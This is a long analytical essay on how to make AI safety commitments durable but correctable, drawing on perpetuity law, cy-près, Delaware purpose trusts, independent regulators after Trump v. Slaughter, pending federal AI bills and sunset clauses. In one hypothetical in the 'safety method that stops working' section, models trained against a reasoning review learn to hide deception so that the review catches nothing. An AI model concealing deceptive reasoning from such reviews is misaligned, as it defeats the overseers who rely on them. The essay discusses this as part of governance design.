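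John Stuart Mill attacked perpetual endowments in an 1833 article on church and corporation property. Enforcing a bequest forever, he wrote, makes "a dead man's intentions for a single day a rule for subsequent centuries," although the man might have changed his mind the next morning. Mill wanted the state to respect a founder's wishes only during the founder's life and for as long afterward as a prudent person could foresee. In an 1869 essay he still defended endowments as a way to pay for ideas that neither the market nor the majority would support, provided the state could revise old endowments.

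Mill's test gives different answers for different parts of an AI trust. A founder who endowed a school in 1833 could safely assume that children would still need teaching in 1883, but nobody today can say with similar confidence how developers will test AI models in 2036. An instruction about a testing method would therefore stop deserving obedience within a few years, while a general aim of preventing catastrophe could deserve it for much longer.

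### Lives in being plus 21 years

English judges began to develop the rule against perpetuities in the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* of 1682. Under the rule, a future interest in property is valid only if it is certain to vest, if it ever does, within 21 years after the death of a "life in being," meaning someone who was alive when the owner created the interest. An interest vests when a particular person becomes definitely entitled to it.

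Suppose Alice dies in 2027. Her will leaves shares in trust for her son Ben, who has no children, and after his death to the first of his children to reach the age of 30. Ben is the life in being. He might have a daughter in 2030 and die in 2031, which would put the deadline in 2052, but his daughter would not turn 30 until 2060. The gift to Ben's children is void from the start, because the rule strikes down any gift that could conceivably miss the deadline. If Alice had chosen the age of 21 instead, the gift would have been valid, since the daughter would have reached 21 in 2051 and no child of Ben's could take longer than 21 years after his death. (The law makes an allowance for pregnancy.)

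A careful lawyer could have given Alice more time by naming other people as the lives in being. If the lawyer had named a dozen babies born in 2026 and the last of them had died in 2121, the deadline would have been 2142. The rule therefore let the dead control property for more than a century, several times Jefferson's 19 years.

Since the 1980s most American states have loosened the rule or dropped it. A 1986 uniform act, which many states adopted, saves any interest that actually vests within 90 years. Under that act Ben's daughter would get her shares in 2060, before the new deadline of 2117.

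Delaware went further in 1995, when the General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 5, Title 25, Delaware Code* confined the rule to land. Under the current Delaware Code's *Rule against perpetuities*, a trust can hold land for 110 years and personal property, including company shares, forever. States loosened the rule largely to attract trust business. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion in trust assets had moved to states that had abolished it. The later generations whom the old rule protected had no part in this competition between states.

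Delaware also allows trusts that would have been invalid at common law. A trust traditionally needed either a charitable purpose or identifiable beneficiaries, because otherwise nobody could take the trustees to court. Judges made small exceptions for purposes such as the care of pets and graves. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, limits other noncharitable purpose trusts to 21 years, but Delaware sets no time limit. *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), by the Delaware law firm Morris Nichols, reports that people use these trusts to keep car collections together, to look after cryogenically preserved people and, increasingly, to maintain the stewardship of a business. Anthropic's Trust belongs to this last group.

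### How cy-près works

Cy-près grew after the Reformation, when English law turned against Catholic practices. Hundreds of charitable trusts called chantries existed to pay for masses that had become illegal, so their money needed new uses (New York Community Trust, 2024). In a 1619 case, a donor had left a quarter of the proceeds of some land to a priest to pray for the donor's soul. The judge, Lord Bacon, gave that quarter to the poor of two towns and left the donor's gifts for a road and a church unchanged.

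The fullest American account of the doctrine is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, an 1867 ruling usually called *Jackson v. Phillips*. The judges linked the two limits, reasoning that because the law lets a charity last forever, a court needs wide discretion to vary the details, or many charities would fail through events "which no human foresight could provide against." One of their examples answers Turgot's complaint. Queen Elizabeth I had founded a hospital for forty lepers, and by the time the case reached court, three lepers remained. Lord Eldon turned it into a general infirmary that gave preference to any leper who applied.

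A cy-près case starts when someone, usually a trustee, asks a court to change the trust. Under Vermont Statutes' *Cy Pres* (2018), any interested person or the attorney general can also ask. Attorneys general have this role because a charity benefits the public, and no single member of the public has enough of a stake to sue.

The person asking must then show that the original purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable. Under the traditional doctrine, the founder must also have had a general charitable intention that went beyond the particular purpose. If the court finds no such intention, the trust fails and the money usually goes to the founder's estate, according to *Beyond Donor Intent*. Relatives who would inherit therefore have a reason to argue that the founder cared only about the purpose that failed. The Massachusetts judges applied the first requirement strictly, holding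 that a court may not change a gift for reasons of "policy or convenience" when it can carry out the gift as the founder directed.

Finally, the court looks for the nearest workable purpose. It reads the rest of the will for evidence of what the founder cared about and usually approves a written plan, called a scheme, after hearing from the trustees and the attorney general.

### An anti-slavery fund after abolition

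Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to trustees, including William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, for books, newspapers and speeches meant to turn the public against slavery and so end it. He left another $2,000 to help people who had escaped from slavery. While the judges were considering a dispute over his will, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Some of Jackson's heirs argued that the trust had achieved its purpose and that the money should go to them.

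The court refused, finding that Jackson had wanted to educate the public morally and improve the lives of Black Americans, and that abolition had completed neither task. It relied on an English precedent. In 1670 Lady Mico had left £1,000 to buy the freedom of slaves, and after Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies, the fund went to schools for the freed people.

A court official then had to decide how to use the money. Four of the seven active trustees wanted to give part of it to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly paper by then campaigning for equal political rights. The other three wanted to give all of it to an organization that ran schools for freed people in the South. The official chose the schools, reasoning that the paper, with a circulation of at most 3,000, would do little for freed people, and that the goal Jackson had wanted such publications to serve had already been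 achieved without them. He sent the small remainder of the second fund to poor Black residents of the Boston area, and the court added a preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

The trustees kept arguing over whether campaigns for Black suffrage or for women's rights would fit Jackson's will better than schools, according to a record in the Boston Public Library. Edmund Jackson, the founder's brother and one of the trustees, thought the court had no right to decide where the money went, according to the online archive Digital Commonwealth. In 1869, in *Attorney General v. Garrison*, the judges unanimously held that the earlier decree required the trustees to fund the schools.

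Jackson had also left $5,000 to campaign for laws giving women the vote and equal civil rights. The court held that this gift was not charitable because it aimed to change the law. Many American courts have since relaxed that rule, but English law still denies charitable status to trusts with mainly political purposes. A trust set up to campaign for AI safety legislation might therefore fall outside charity law, and so outside traditional cy-près.

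### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck of Marin County, near San Francisco, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to charity. Her will required the trustees to spend the money in Marin. Her main asset was oil company stock, which her estate valued at about $11.7 million for tax purposes. Shell bought the stock in 1979 for more than $250 million.

Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. The distribution trustee, the San Francisco Foundation, served five counties. According to the foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, it was soon giving three times as much in Marin as in the other four combined, although Marin had 7 percent of the Bay Area's people. In 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the money elsewhere.

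Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, explains why the request was weak. Nobody seriously argued that spending the money in Marin was illegal or impossible, so the case depended on whether it was "impracticable." The foundation's own director had written in 1983 that worthwhile grant requests in Marin exceeded the trust's income and would probably continue to do so for at least five years. According to a 1979 memorandum for the foundation, no American court had yet applied cy-près as liberally as the foundation's plan would require. The foundation's best hope was to persuade higher courts to change the law, but it never appealed. It settled in July 1986 and gave up the trusteeship, and a new Marin foundation took over the following January.

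The money could have done more good in poorer places, but that did not mean the original purpose had failed. The next year the court considered 21 proposals for projects that would be based in Marin and benefit "all humankind," as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. It chose three, one of which became a research institute on aging. Dale notes that Buck's will had limited where the trustees could spend the money but not who could benefit.

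Community foundations can usually change the purpose of a gift without going to court, because their rules give them a variance power. Their founders included it because they feared that dead donors would keep control of gifts. The San Francisco Foundation had this power but could not use it in practice, because that took a unanimous vote and the committee could never agree. Even so, Buck's lawyer testified that he would not have recommended the foundation if he had known about the power.

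### Wider tests, and deviation

The Uniform Trust Code makes cy-près easier to get. Maine Revised Statutes' *Cy pres*, which follows the code, adds "wasteful" to the list of reasons for applying it. Lopez, in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, calls the code's version the most important change to the doctrine since the nineteenth century, partly because courts now presume that the founder had a general charitable intention, which was traditionally a separate requirement. The wider test might still not have freed the Buck money, because a grant that does real good in Marin is hard to call wasteful.

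England's Charities Act 2011 goes further. A court or the Charity Commission, the regulator, can change a charity's purposes if they no longer provide "a suitable and effective method of using the property," or if the area or group of people the founder chose is no longer suitable. Under these rules, the San Francisco Foundation would have had a much better case. When choosing new purposes, the court or Commission must consider the spirit of the gift, how close the new purposes are to the old ones, and whether they will be effective in current social and economic conditions. Trustees have a duty to seek a change when one is needed.

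Under the separate doctrine of deviation, a court can change the trustees' instructions while keeping the trust's purpose. The doctrine applies to private trusts as well as charities. When the newspaper publisher Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911, his will forbade his trustees to sell the shares in the company that published the New York *World*. By 1931 the paper was losing a lot of money, and a court allowed the sale because the ban threatened Pulitzer's main aim of providing for his family.

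The difference between cy-près and deviation blurs in hard cases. In one Massachusetts case, a donor had endowed prizes for discoveries about heat and light, but the income was more than the trustees could sensibly spend on prizes. The court let them spend the surplus on books, apparatus and experiments that would encourage such discoveries. Judges treated the case as cy-près, but the change looks much like deviation, since the money still went to the science the donor had chosen.

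### What reaches a Delaware purpose trust

Delaware's cy-près statute covers noncharitable purpose trusts as well as charitable ones. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), the Court of Chancery must modify or end a trust if its purpose becomes unlawful under the state or federal constitution, or if the trust would "no longer serve any charitable or noncharitable purpose." No one has to prove that the founder had a general intention. But the statute does not mention impracticability or waste, so it applies in fewer situations than the older doctrine. The trust deed can override the statute.

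The founder and the people who run the trust can change its purpose without a court. The Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025) requires the written consent or nonobjection of the trustors (the people who set up the trust), all current fiduciaries, and the beneficiaries. They can change even a material purpose unless the deed forbids it, and no fiduciary has a duty to agree. Until recently, it was unclear how a purpose trust could use this procedure, because it has no beneficiaries. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which became law in August 2025, clarified that a trust without beneficiaries does not need their consent, but does need the agreement of any "enforcer", a person whom the deed or the court has appointed to hold the trustees to the purpose.

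Under the same act, people can ask a court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if they have an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest," and the deed can give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. The act does not give the attorney general the role that charity law does. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists no changes to these rules in this year's trust legislation.

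The Court of Chancery could probably still use its general powers over trusts to replace a method that no longer works, a change known as deviation, because the cy-près statute restricts only changes that "alter or eliminate" a trust's purpose. How far that helps depends on whether the deed treats the method as part of the purpose.

### A safety method that stops working

Suppose an AI company sets up a Delaware purpose trust in 2027, with the company as trustor, five trustees and one enforcer. The trust holds a special share that lets it block the release of a model. Before each release, reviewers must check a sample of the model's written reasoning (the notes it produces while working on a problem) for signs of deception. In 2030 researchers show that the notes no longer reflect how new models reach their answers, so the review catches nothing. A year later they find that the company has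 been training models until their notes pass the review, which has taught the models to hide deception.

What happens next depends largely on the wording of the deed. If the deed defines the trust's purpose as preventing the company's models from causing catastrophic harm, and requires the review in a separate clause, the trustees could ask the court to replace the review through deviation, and they would have strong evidence. They would not need the court if the deed let them choose a new method themselves.

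In a second version, the purpose is "to ensure that reviewers read and approve the written reasoning of every model before release," so replacing the review would change the purpose. The cy-près statute would probably not help, because reviewers can still legally read the reasoning. A lawyer could argue that a harmful review serves no purpose, but the trust would be doing what its deed requires. The remaining route requires the consent of the company, the trustees and the enforcer. The company might refuse, preferring a review that every model passes to a new test that would delay some releases.

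The table applies four cy-près tests to this second version, treating it for the first three as a charitable trust whose founder also had a general intention to prevent harm.

| Test | Review catches nothing | Review does harm | Review works, but a newer test is far better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional cy-près | Probably allows a change | Allows a change | Does not |
| Uniform Trust Code | Allows a change | Allows a change | Only if the court finds the review wasteful |
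| England's Charities Act | Allows a change | Allows a change | Probably allows a change |
| Delaware's statute | Probably does not | Uncertain | Does not |

The last column would be the most common situation in AI, because methods usually lose their value gradually. A test that used to catch most dangerous behavior might come to catch a third of it, while a newer one catches nearly all. Under the traditional doctrine, the trustees would be in the San Francisco Foundation's position. They would have a good case for a better use of the trust but could not point to a failure. Only the English test deals directly with gradual obsolescence.

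### Judges and the public

Cy-près is good evidence that a court can revise a founder's instructions and stay faithful to the founder's purpose. Francis Jackson's money still helped the people he cared about after his plan for it had become pointless. Advocates of entrenched AI rules can fairly cite this against the claim that a lasting commitment must freeze the judgments of the people who made it.

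Cy-près answers only part of the dead-hand objection. It corrects errors, but the founder's authority survives because the court still asks what the founder would have wanted. Judges have to guess because the founder is usually dead, whereas a legislature can ask the present majority. A statute that required judges in 2040 to follow the 2027 legislature's intention as nearly as possible would bypass that majority, the people most entitled to decide.

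Judges also do worse when choosing the nearest purpose is a contested policy question. Jackson's trustees had known him and shared his cause, but they still split four to three over schools and political campaigning. Each side had a reasonable claim to be closer to his intention, and a court official decided between them. If an AI trust's safety method failed, some trustees might think the nearest substitute was a halt to new models, while others might prefer to release models faster to fund safety research. A judge choosing between them would be making AI policy without answering to voters.

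Courts are also slow. The Buck litigation took about two years, and Jackson's estate was in dispute for most of a decade. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years, so a court might replace one outdated method with another.

The largest difference between a charity and a trust like Anthropic's is that an attorney general represents the public's interest in a charity. In Jackson's case the judges would not rule until the attorney general had become a party, and in the Buck case California's attorney general pressed the foundation to study Marin's needs. Nobody has that role in a Delaware purpose trust unless the deed creates it. Anthropic's deed gives enforcement powers to the company and some long-term stockholders. The deed is unpublished, as loops notes, so outsiders cannot check whether it excludes the cy-près statute or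 the consent procedure.

A founder could narrow this gap without any new law by naming a public official, such as the state's attorney general, as an enforcer. The official could decline the role, but one who accepted could sue trustees who had stopped doing their job, and would have to agree before anyone used the consent procedure to change the purpose. This veto would let the public block useful updates as well as attempts to weaken the trust. It would do the least damage if the deed let trustees change their methods on their own and required the official's consent only to change the purpose.

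## Independent regulators insulated from elected governments

A legislature can also entrench a safety policy by assigning it to officials whom the next election will not replace. It sets a goal by statute and lets an agency decide how to meet it. The agency's leaders serve fixed terms that outlast a government, and a president or minister cannot dismiss them over a disagreement. The agency's budget does not depend on a yearly vote. An AI regulator of this kind could change a compute threshold within weeks, which would be impossible if the threshold were written into a constitution.

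The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has all these features. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the bank pays its costs from its own earnings. Congress set its main goals, stable prices and maximum employment, and could change them by ordinary statute. In Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. Economists call this instrument independence, as opposed to goal independence, in which the bank picks its own target. Instrument independence is easier to reconcile with democratic correctability because voters keep control of the goal.

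### Promises that governments have reason to break

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard argument for binding officials in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but stops being the best one to carry out. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and declares that it will not pay for dams. People foresee that once houses are there, dams will be worth the cost and the government will build them, so they build the houses.

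Robert Barro and David Gordon built a simple model of inflation in 1983. In one version, the government's loss is π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages, and b is the value the government puts on the extra jobs that surprise inflation creates. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing π = b.

If b is 4, the government will choose 4 percent inflation. Workers know this and ask for wages to match, so the inflation surprises no one and creates no extra jobs, and the loss is 8. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of 0. A promise would not be enough, because if people believed it, the government could break it and reduce its loss to −8. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who cares more about inflation than the government does, which in this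 model means one with a smaller b.

The best argument for insulating an AI regulator is that an elected government may not carry out its threats to block unsafe models. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model that fails its safety tests, and a developer then spends a billion dollars on one that fails. The money is gone, hospitals and the armed forces want the model, and a rival country is about to release something similar. The government may well let it through with a few conditions, and a developer who expects that has less reason to be careful in the first place. Officials who would gain nothing from the release could make the threat believable. This argument does not assume that later majorities will be foolish.

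### The central-bank evidence

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence on central bank independence in 1993. They scored the central banks of 16 rich countries for independence and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. The correlation was about −0.84. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, had inflation of about 3 percent a year, while Spain and New Zealand, with the least independent, had about 8 percent. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so countries seemed able to keep inflation low without harming either.

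A comparison of sixteen countries cannot show whether central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued soon afterward that where the financial industry strongly opposed inflation, it had secured both an independent bank and low inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron used a larger sample, allowed for other differences such as openness to trade, and found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation. An earlier study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had found that in developing countries the turnover of a bank's governors predicted inflation, but its legal independence did not.

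Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies of central bank independence in 2010 and found that published results were biased toward a strong effect on inflation, but that a real effect remained after they corrected for this. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues had reported in 2008 that reforms granting independence did little in countries where politicians faced few limits on their power. Insulation probably does reduce inflation, but by less than the 1993 chart suggests, and mainly where politicians already tend to obey rules.

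### How far AI safety resembles inflation control

Statisticians publish an inflation rate every month, so if a central bank has a 2 percent target and inflation reaches 6 percent, everyone can see the failure and the bank can correct it. AI safety has no comparable number. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases on the FRONTIER Act that the technology is "hard to measure" and changes too quickly for legislation to keep pace.

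An AI catastrophe would be a clear sign of failure, but voters would learn very little from its absence. Suppose a good regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a bad one lets it rise to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent under the good regulator and 90 percent under the bad one. A voter who initially thought the country equally likely to have either kind would, after ten such years, put the chance that it had the good one at only 52 percent.

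Other safety regulators face the same difficulty and have partly solved it. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year, and engineers estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable data on how AI systems fail. Incident reports would help, but a rise in reports could result from either more dangerous models or more honest reporting by companies.

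Insulating an AI regulator from elected governments could also require a country to give up more than insulating a central bank does. Most economists think that accepting higher inflation produces no lasting increase in jobs, so a country gives up little by letting a central bank ignore demands for it. Holding back an AI model can delay medicines and lose a country its advantage over rivals, and people sincerely disagree about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Time inconsistency explains why a government might break a promise it still believes in, but it doesn't justify taking that disagreement away from voters.

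### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018) under which a democracy may legitimately give power to officials whom politicians cannot control from day to day. The table applies five of them.

| Condition | Monetary policy | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state a goal and monitor it | Yes, with an inflation target | Partly, since nobody agrees on a measure |
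| Public preferences are fairly settled | Mostly | Yes on avoiding catastrophe, no on how much delay to accept |
| Politicians cannot make believable promises | Yes | Yes, when a finished model fails a test |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Not yet, since tests can miss dangerous abilities |
| Officials make no large choices about values or the distribution of power | Mostly, though critics dispute this | Depends on the task |

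Tucker adds that legislators must be able to oversee the agency, and that its leaders should care about their public reputation, since nobody can order them to do well. He also wants the law to specify in advance what happens in an emergency the agency's powers do not cover.

The last condition in the table separates two jobs an AI regulator might have. Checking whether a model meets a standard legislators have set is fairly close to what Tucker would allow, and would become closer as tests improved. Deciding how fast AI should advance is a choice about who becomes rich and powerful, within and between countries, and under his conditions it belongs to elected politicians. A legislature that wants to limit the pace of development could set the limit itself and let the agency enforce it.

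### Ways around insulation

Turkey's central bank was legally independent when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, replaced its governor three times between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

How well a protected budget insulates an agency also depends on who runs it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement meant to keep Congress from cutting off its funding. In February 2025 its acting director, chosen by Trump, told staff to stop most work and declined to request more money. Congress then cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. A president can also leave an agency's seats empty, as happened with the Medicare payment board.

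An AI regulator would need more staff and equipment than most agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a blueprint under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body in the Commerce Department, would conduct mandatory testing. It warned that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to keep up with every frontier release. A government could loosen the rules in practice without changing the statute by letting the regulator's best engineers go.

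### Trump v. Slaughter

Until 2026 American law allowed Congress to protect the heads of some regulatory agencies from dismissal. The precedent was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute lets a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. According to the ABA Journal, the firings were part of a broader campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists.

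The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The FTC exercised that power by writing rules with the force of law, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court. Roberts wrote that any agency that carries out a law against private parties is executive.

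Roberts also argued from correctability, writing that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." In his view, Congress cannot free agencies from politics, because an agency that escapes the president tends to fall under the influence of Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that independence had been centrally important to Congress when it created these agencies, and that the public and regulated companies had relied on it. Voters also choose a president on hundreds of issues at once, so they have no practical way to dismiss one over AI testing, and they cannot vote out a second-term president at all.

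*Slaughter* left the Federal Reserve's status open, noting that the Fed may follow the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early presidents did not fully control. Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in August 2025. *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, kept in place an order that protects her job until the case is over. Otherwise, Roberts wrote in a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, for-cause protection would become "little more than at-will employment." The vote was five to four, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh joining Roberts and the three liberal justices, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026).

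Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) calls the Fed an exception, "perhaps even a unique exception," to the new rule. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the protection as narrow because it rests on the history of monetary policy, and adds that the Court has not settled how much executive power the Fed may exercise while protected. The Fed, which supplies the main evidence for insulated regulators, is therefore now almost the only federal institution that can lawfully be insulated in this way, and it kept that status by one vote.

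### What remains for an American AI commission

An AI commission that wrote testing rules, fined developers or blocked releases would do what the FTC does. Congress could still give commissioners ten-year terms, but a president could dismiss them at any time. The Fed's exception would be hard to extend to it, because AI regulation has no history going back to the 1790s. The closest existing model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, and Trump fired one of its members without cause a year before the ruling.

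The ruling could also give the president powers that Congress meant only for an independent commission. As Roberts noted in *Slaughter*, the Court's practice is to strike out an invalid removal clause and leave the rest of the statute in place. Suppose Congress gave a commission the power to inspect laboratories and halt models only because the commissioners would be independent. A court would probably remove the independence and keep the powers, which the president would then control. Congress could provide that the powers lapse if the protection is struck down, but then a single lawsuit could end the whole safety regime.

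Under *Slaughter*, Congress can still have independent bodies that help with its own work and hold no executive power. The ruling distinguishes powers to investigate and inform from the power to sue. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is one example. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot remove him. A similar office could test models, publish the results and tell Congress when the regulator was ignoring the results, but it could not stop a release.

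The ruling interprets the federal Constitution's division of powers, so it does not apply to the states. California's governor appoints the members of the state's utilities commission to six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote for specified misconduct. California could create an AI commission with the same structure, as long as Congress did not override it.

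### The three federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who examines the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
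| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | A license, which an advanced model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, blocked releases and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, under which the Commerce Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). CAISI would have licensed the private auditors, and developers that broke the rules would have faced a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. On July 23, the two representatives and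 four colleagues from both parties introduced a shorter bill (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, noted that it would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revision dropped that provision, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

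In September, Schiff called for a law requiring every AI developer to have truly independent monitors inside the company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He announced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." The Commerce Secretary would hold the emergency power, which would take effect almost immediately, so the draft meets Tucker's demand that the law specify who decides in a crisis.

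These arrangements do not insulate the regulator from elected government. Hashim and colleagues report no fixed terms, protected budget or expiry date in any of the three bills. The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and the department's usual job is to promote American business. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar double role, promoting nuclear power while regulating it, and split the agency in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. Since *Slaughter*, moving the AI regulator out of Commerce would not protect its head from dismissal, but it would end the conflict between promotion and regulation and give the regulator its own budget.

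The bills would still make federal AI testing more durable than it is now. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, so a successor could close it. Closing a testing body established by statute would require Congress to agree. The private auditors in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would also have some independence from the president, who could not fire them, although whoever licenses them could influence them in other ways.

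### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been asking for rules of this kind since at least June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he then wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation in November:

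- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test and audit them;
- evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people;
- government and industry must pace the frontier as a whole.

Under Amodei's proposals, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Terry wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that the proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory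 capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its leading companies bend regulation to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result, because a few companies care intensely about the rules and the public hardly notices them. Audits and risk assessments cost about the same for a company with ten customers as for one with ten million, so they burden newcomers more. Anthropic could easily afford them, and it would also have expert staff ready to advise the regulator and former employees ready to work there.

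One reply is that the industry does not act as if the rules would benefit it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the auditing in the June draft could expose trade secrets, while AI safety groups favored the measure. Schiff said he was glad that the biggest companies were asking for regulation, but he wants a law because a voluntary promise covers only those who make it. Amodei adds that Anthropic has already begun taking some of these steps alone, including letting in outside evaluators, which burdens it while its rivals do less.

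The charge fits some of Amodei's principles better than others. A waiting period falls hardest on the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, and gives followers time to catch up. Licensing and audits could keep newcomers out, unless the law exempts companies far from the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. Having so few makes it easier to exempt everyone else, but also makes it easy for the labs to coordinate their lobbying. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, which the institute thinks could be faster and more independent at this scale. They would at least not depend on the labs for fees.

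Insulation makes capture harder to correct. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Its members had six-year terms and protection from dismissal, and they admitted no new major airline in forty years. In 1978 Congress ended the board's control of the industry with an ordinary statute. If the 1938 law had required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal, and later majorities had respected that, the airlines could have kept the system with the support of just over one-third of either chamber.

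## Rules that bind now and can be corrected later

Congress could end the airline board's control in 1978 because the law behind it was an ordinary statute. A legislature that wants a rule to be harder to undo than that, but still correctable by its successors, can specify in the rule how it may be changed. Legislators have tried at least six ways to do this.

| Design | What triggers revision | Who decides | How people abuse it |
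|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date | The legislature, which must act to keep the rule | Blocking renewal, or demanding favors for it |
| Delay rule | A first vote to repeal | Two legislatures, with an election between them | Holding the first vote just before an election |
| Mandatory review | A date | A reviewer, whose advice legislators may ignore | Reporting late or shelving the report |
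| Release condition | Evidence that a stated test is met | Whoever certifies the evidence | Appointing friendly certifiers, or none |
| Fixed principle, adjustable numbers | New technical evidence | A regulator | Choosing numbers that empty the principle |
| Easier to tighten than to loosen | A proposal for change | A small majority to tighten, a larger one to loosen | Rushing through strict rules that are hard to undo |

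### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Most laws stay in force if legislators do nothing, but supporters of a law with a sunset clause have to find the votes to keep it.

The USA PATRIOT Act is the best-known American case. Congress passed it in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Of the other two, one let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone under a single court order, and the other let them demand business records. Congress gave these two a new expiry date, along with a 2004 power to watch suspected terrorists who had no known ties to a group. It then extended all three six more times between 2009 and 2019.

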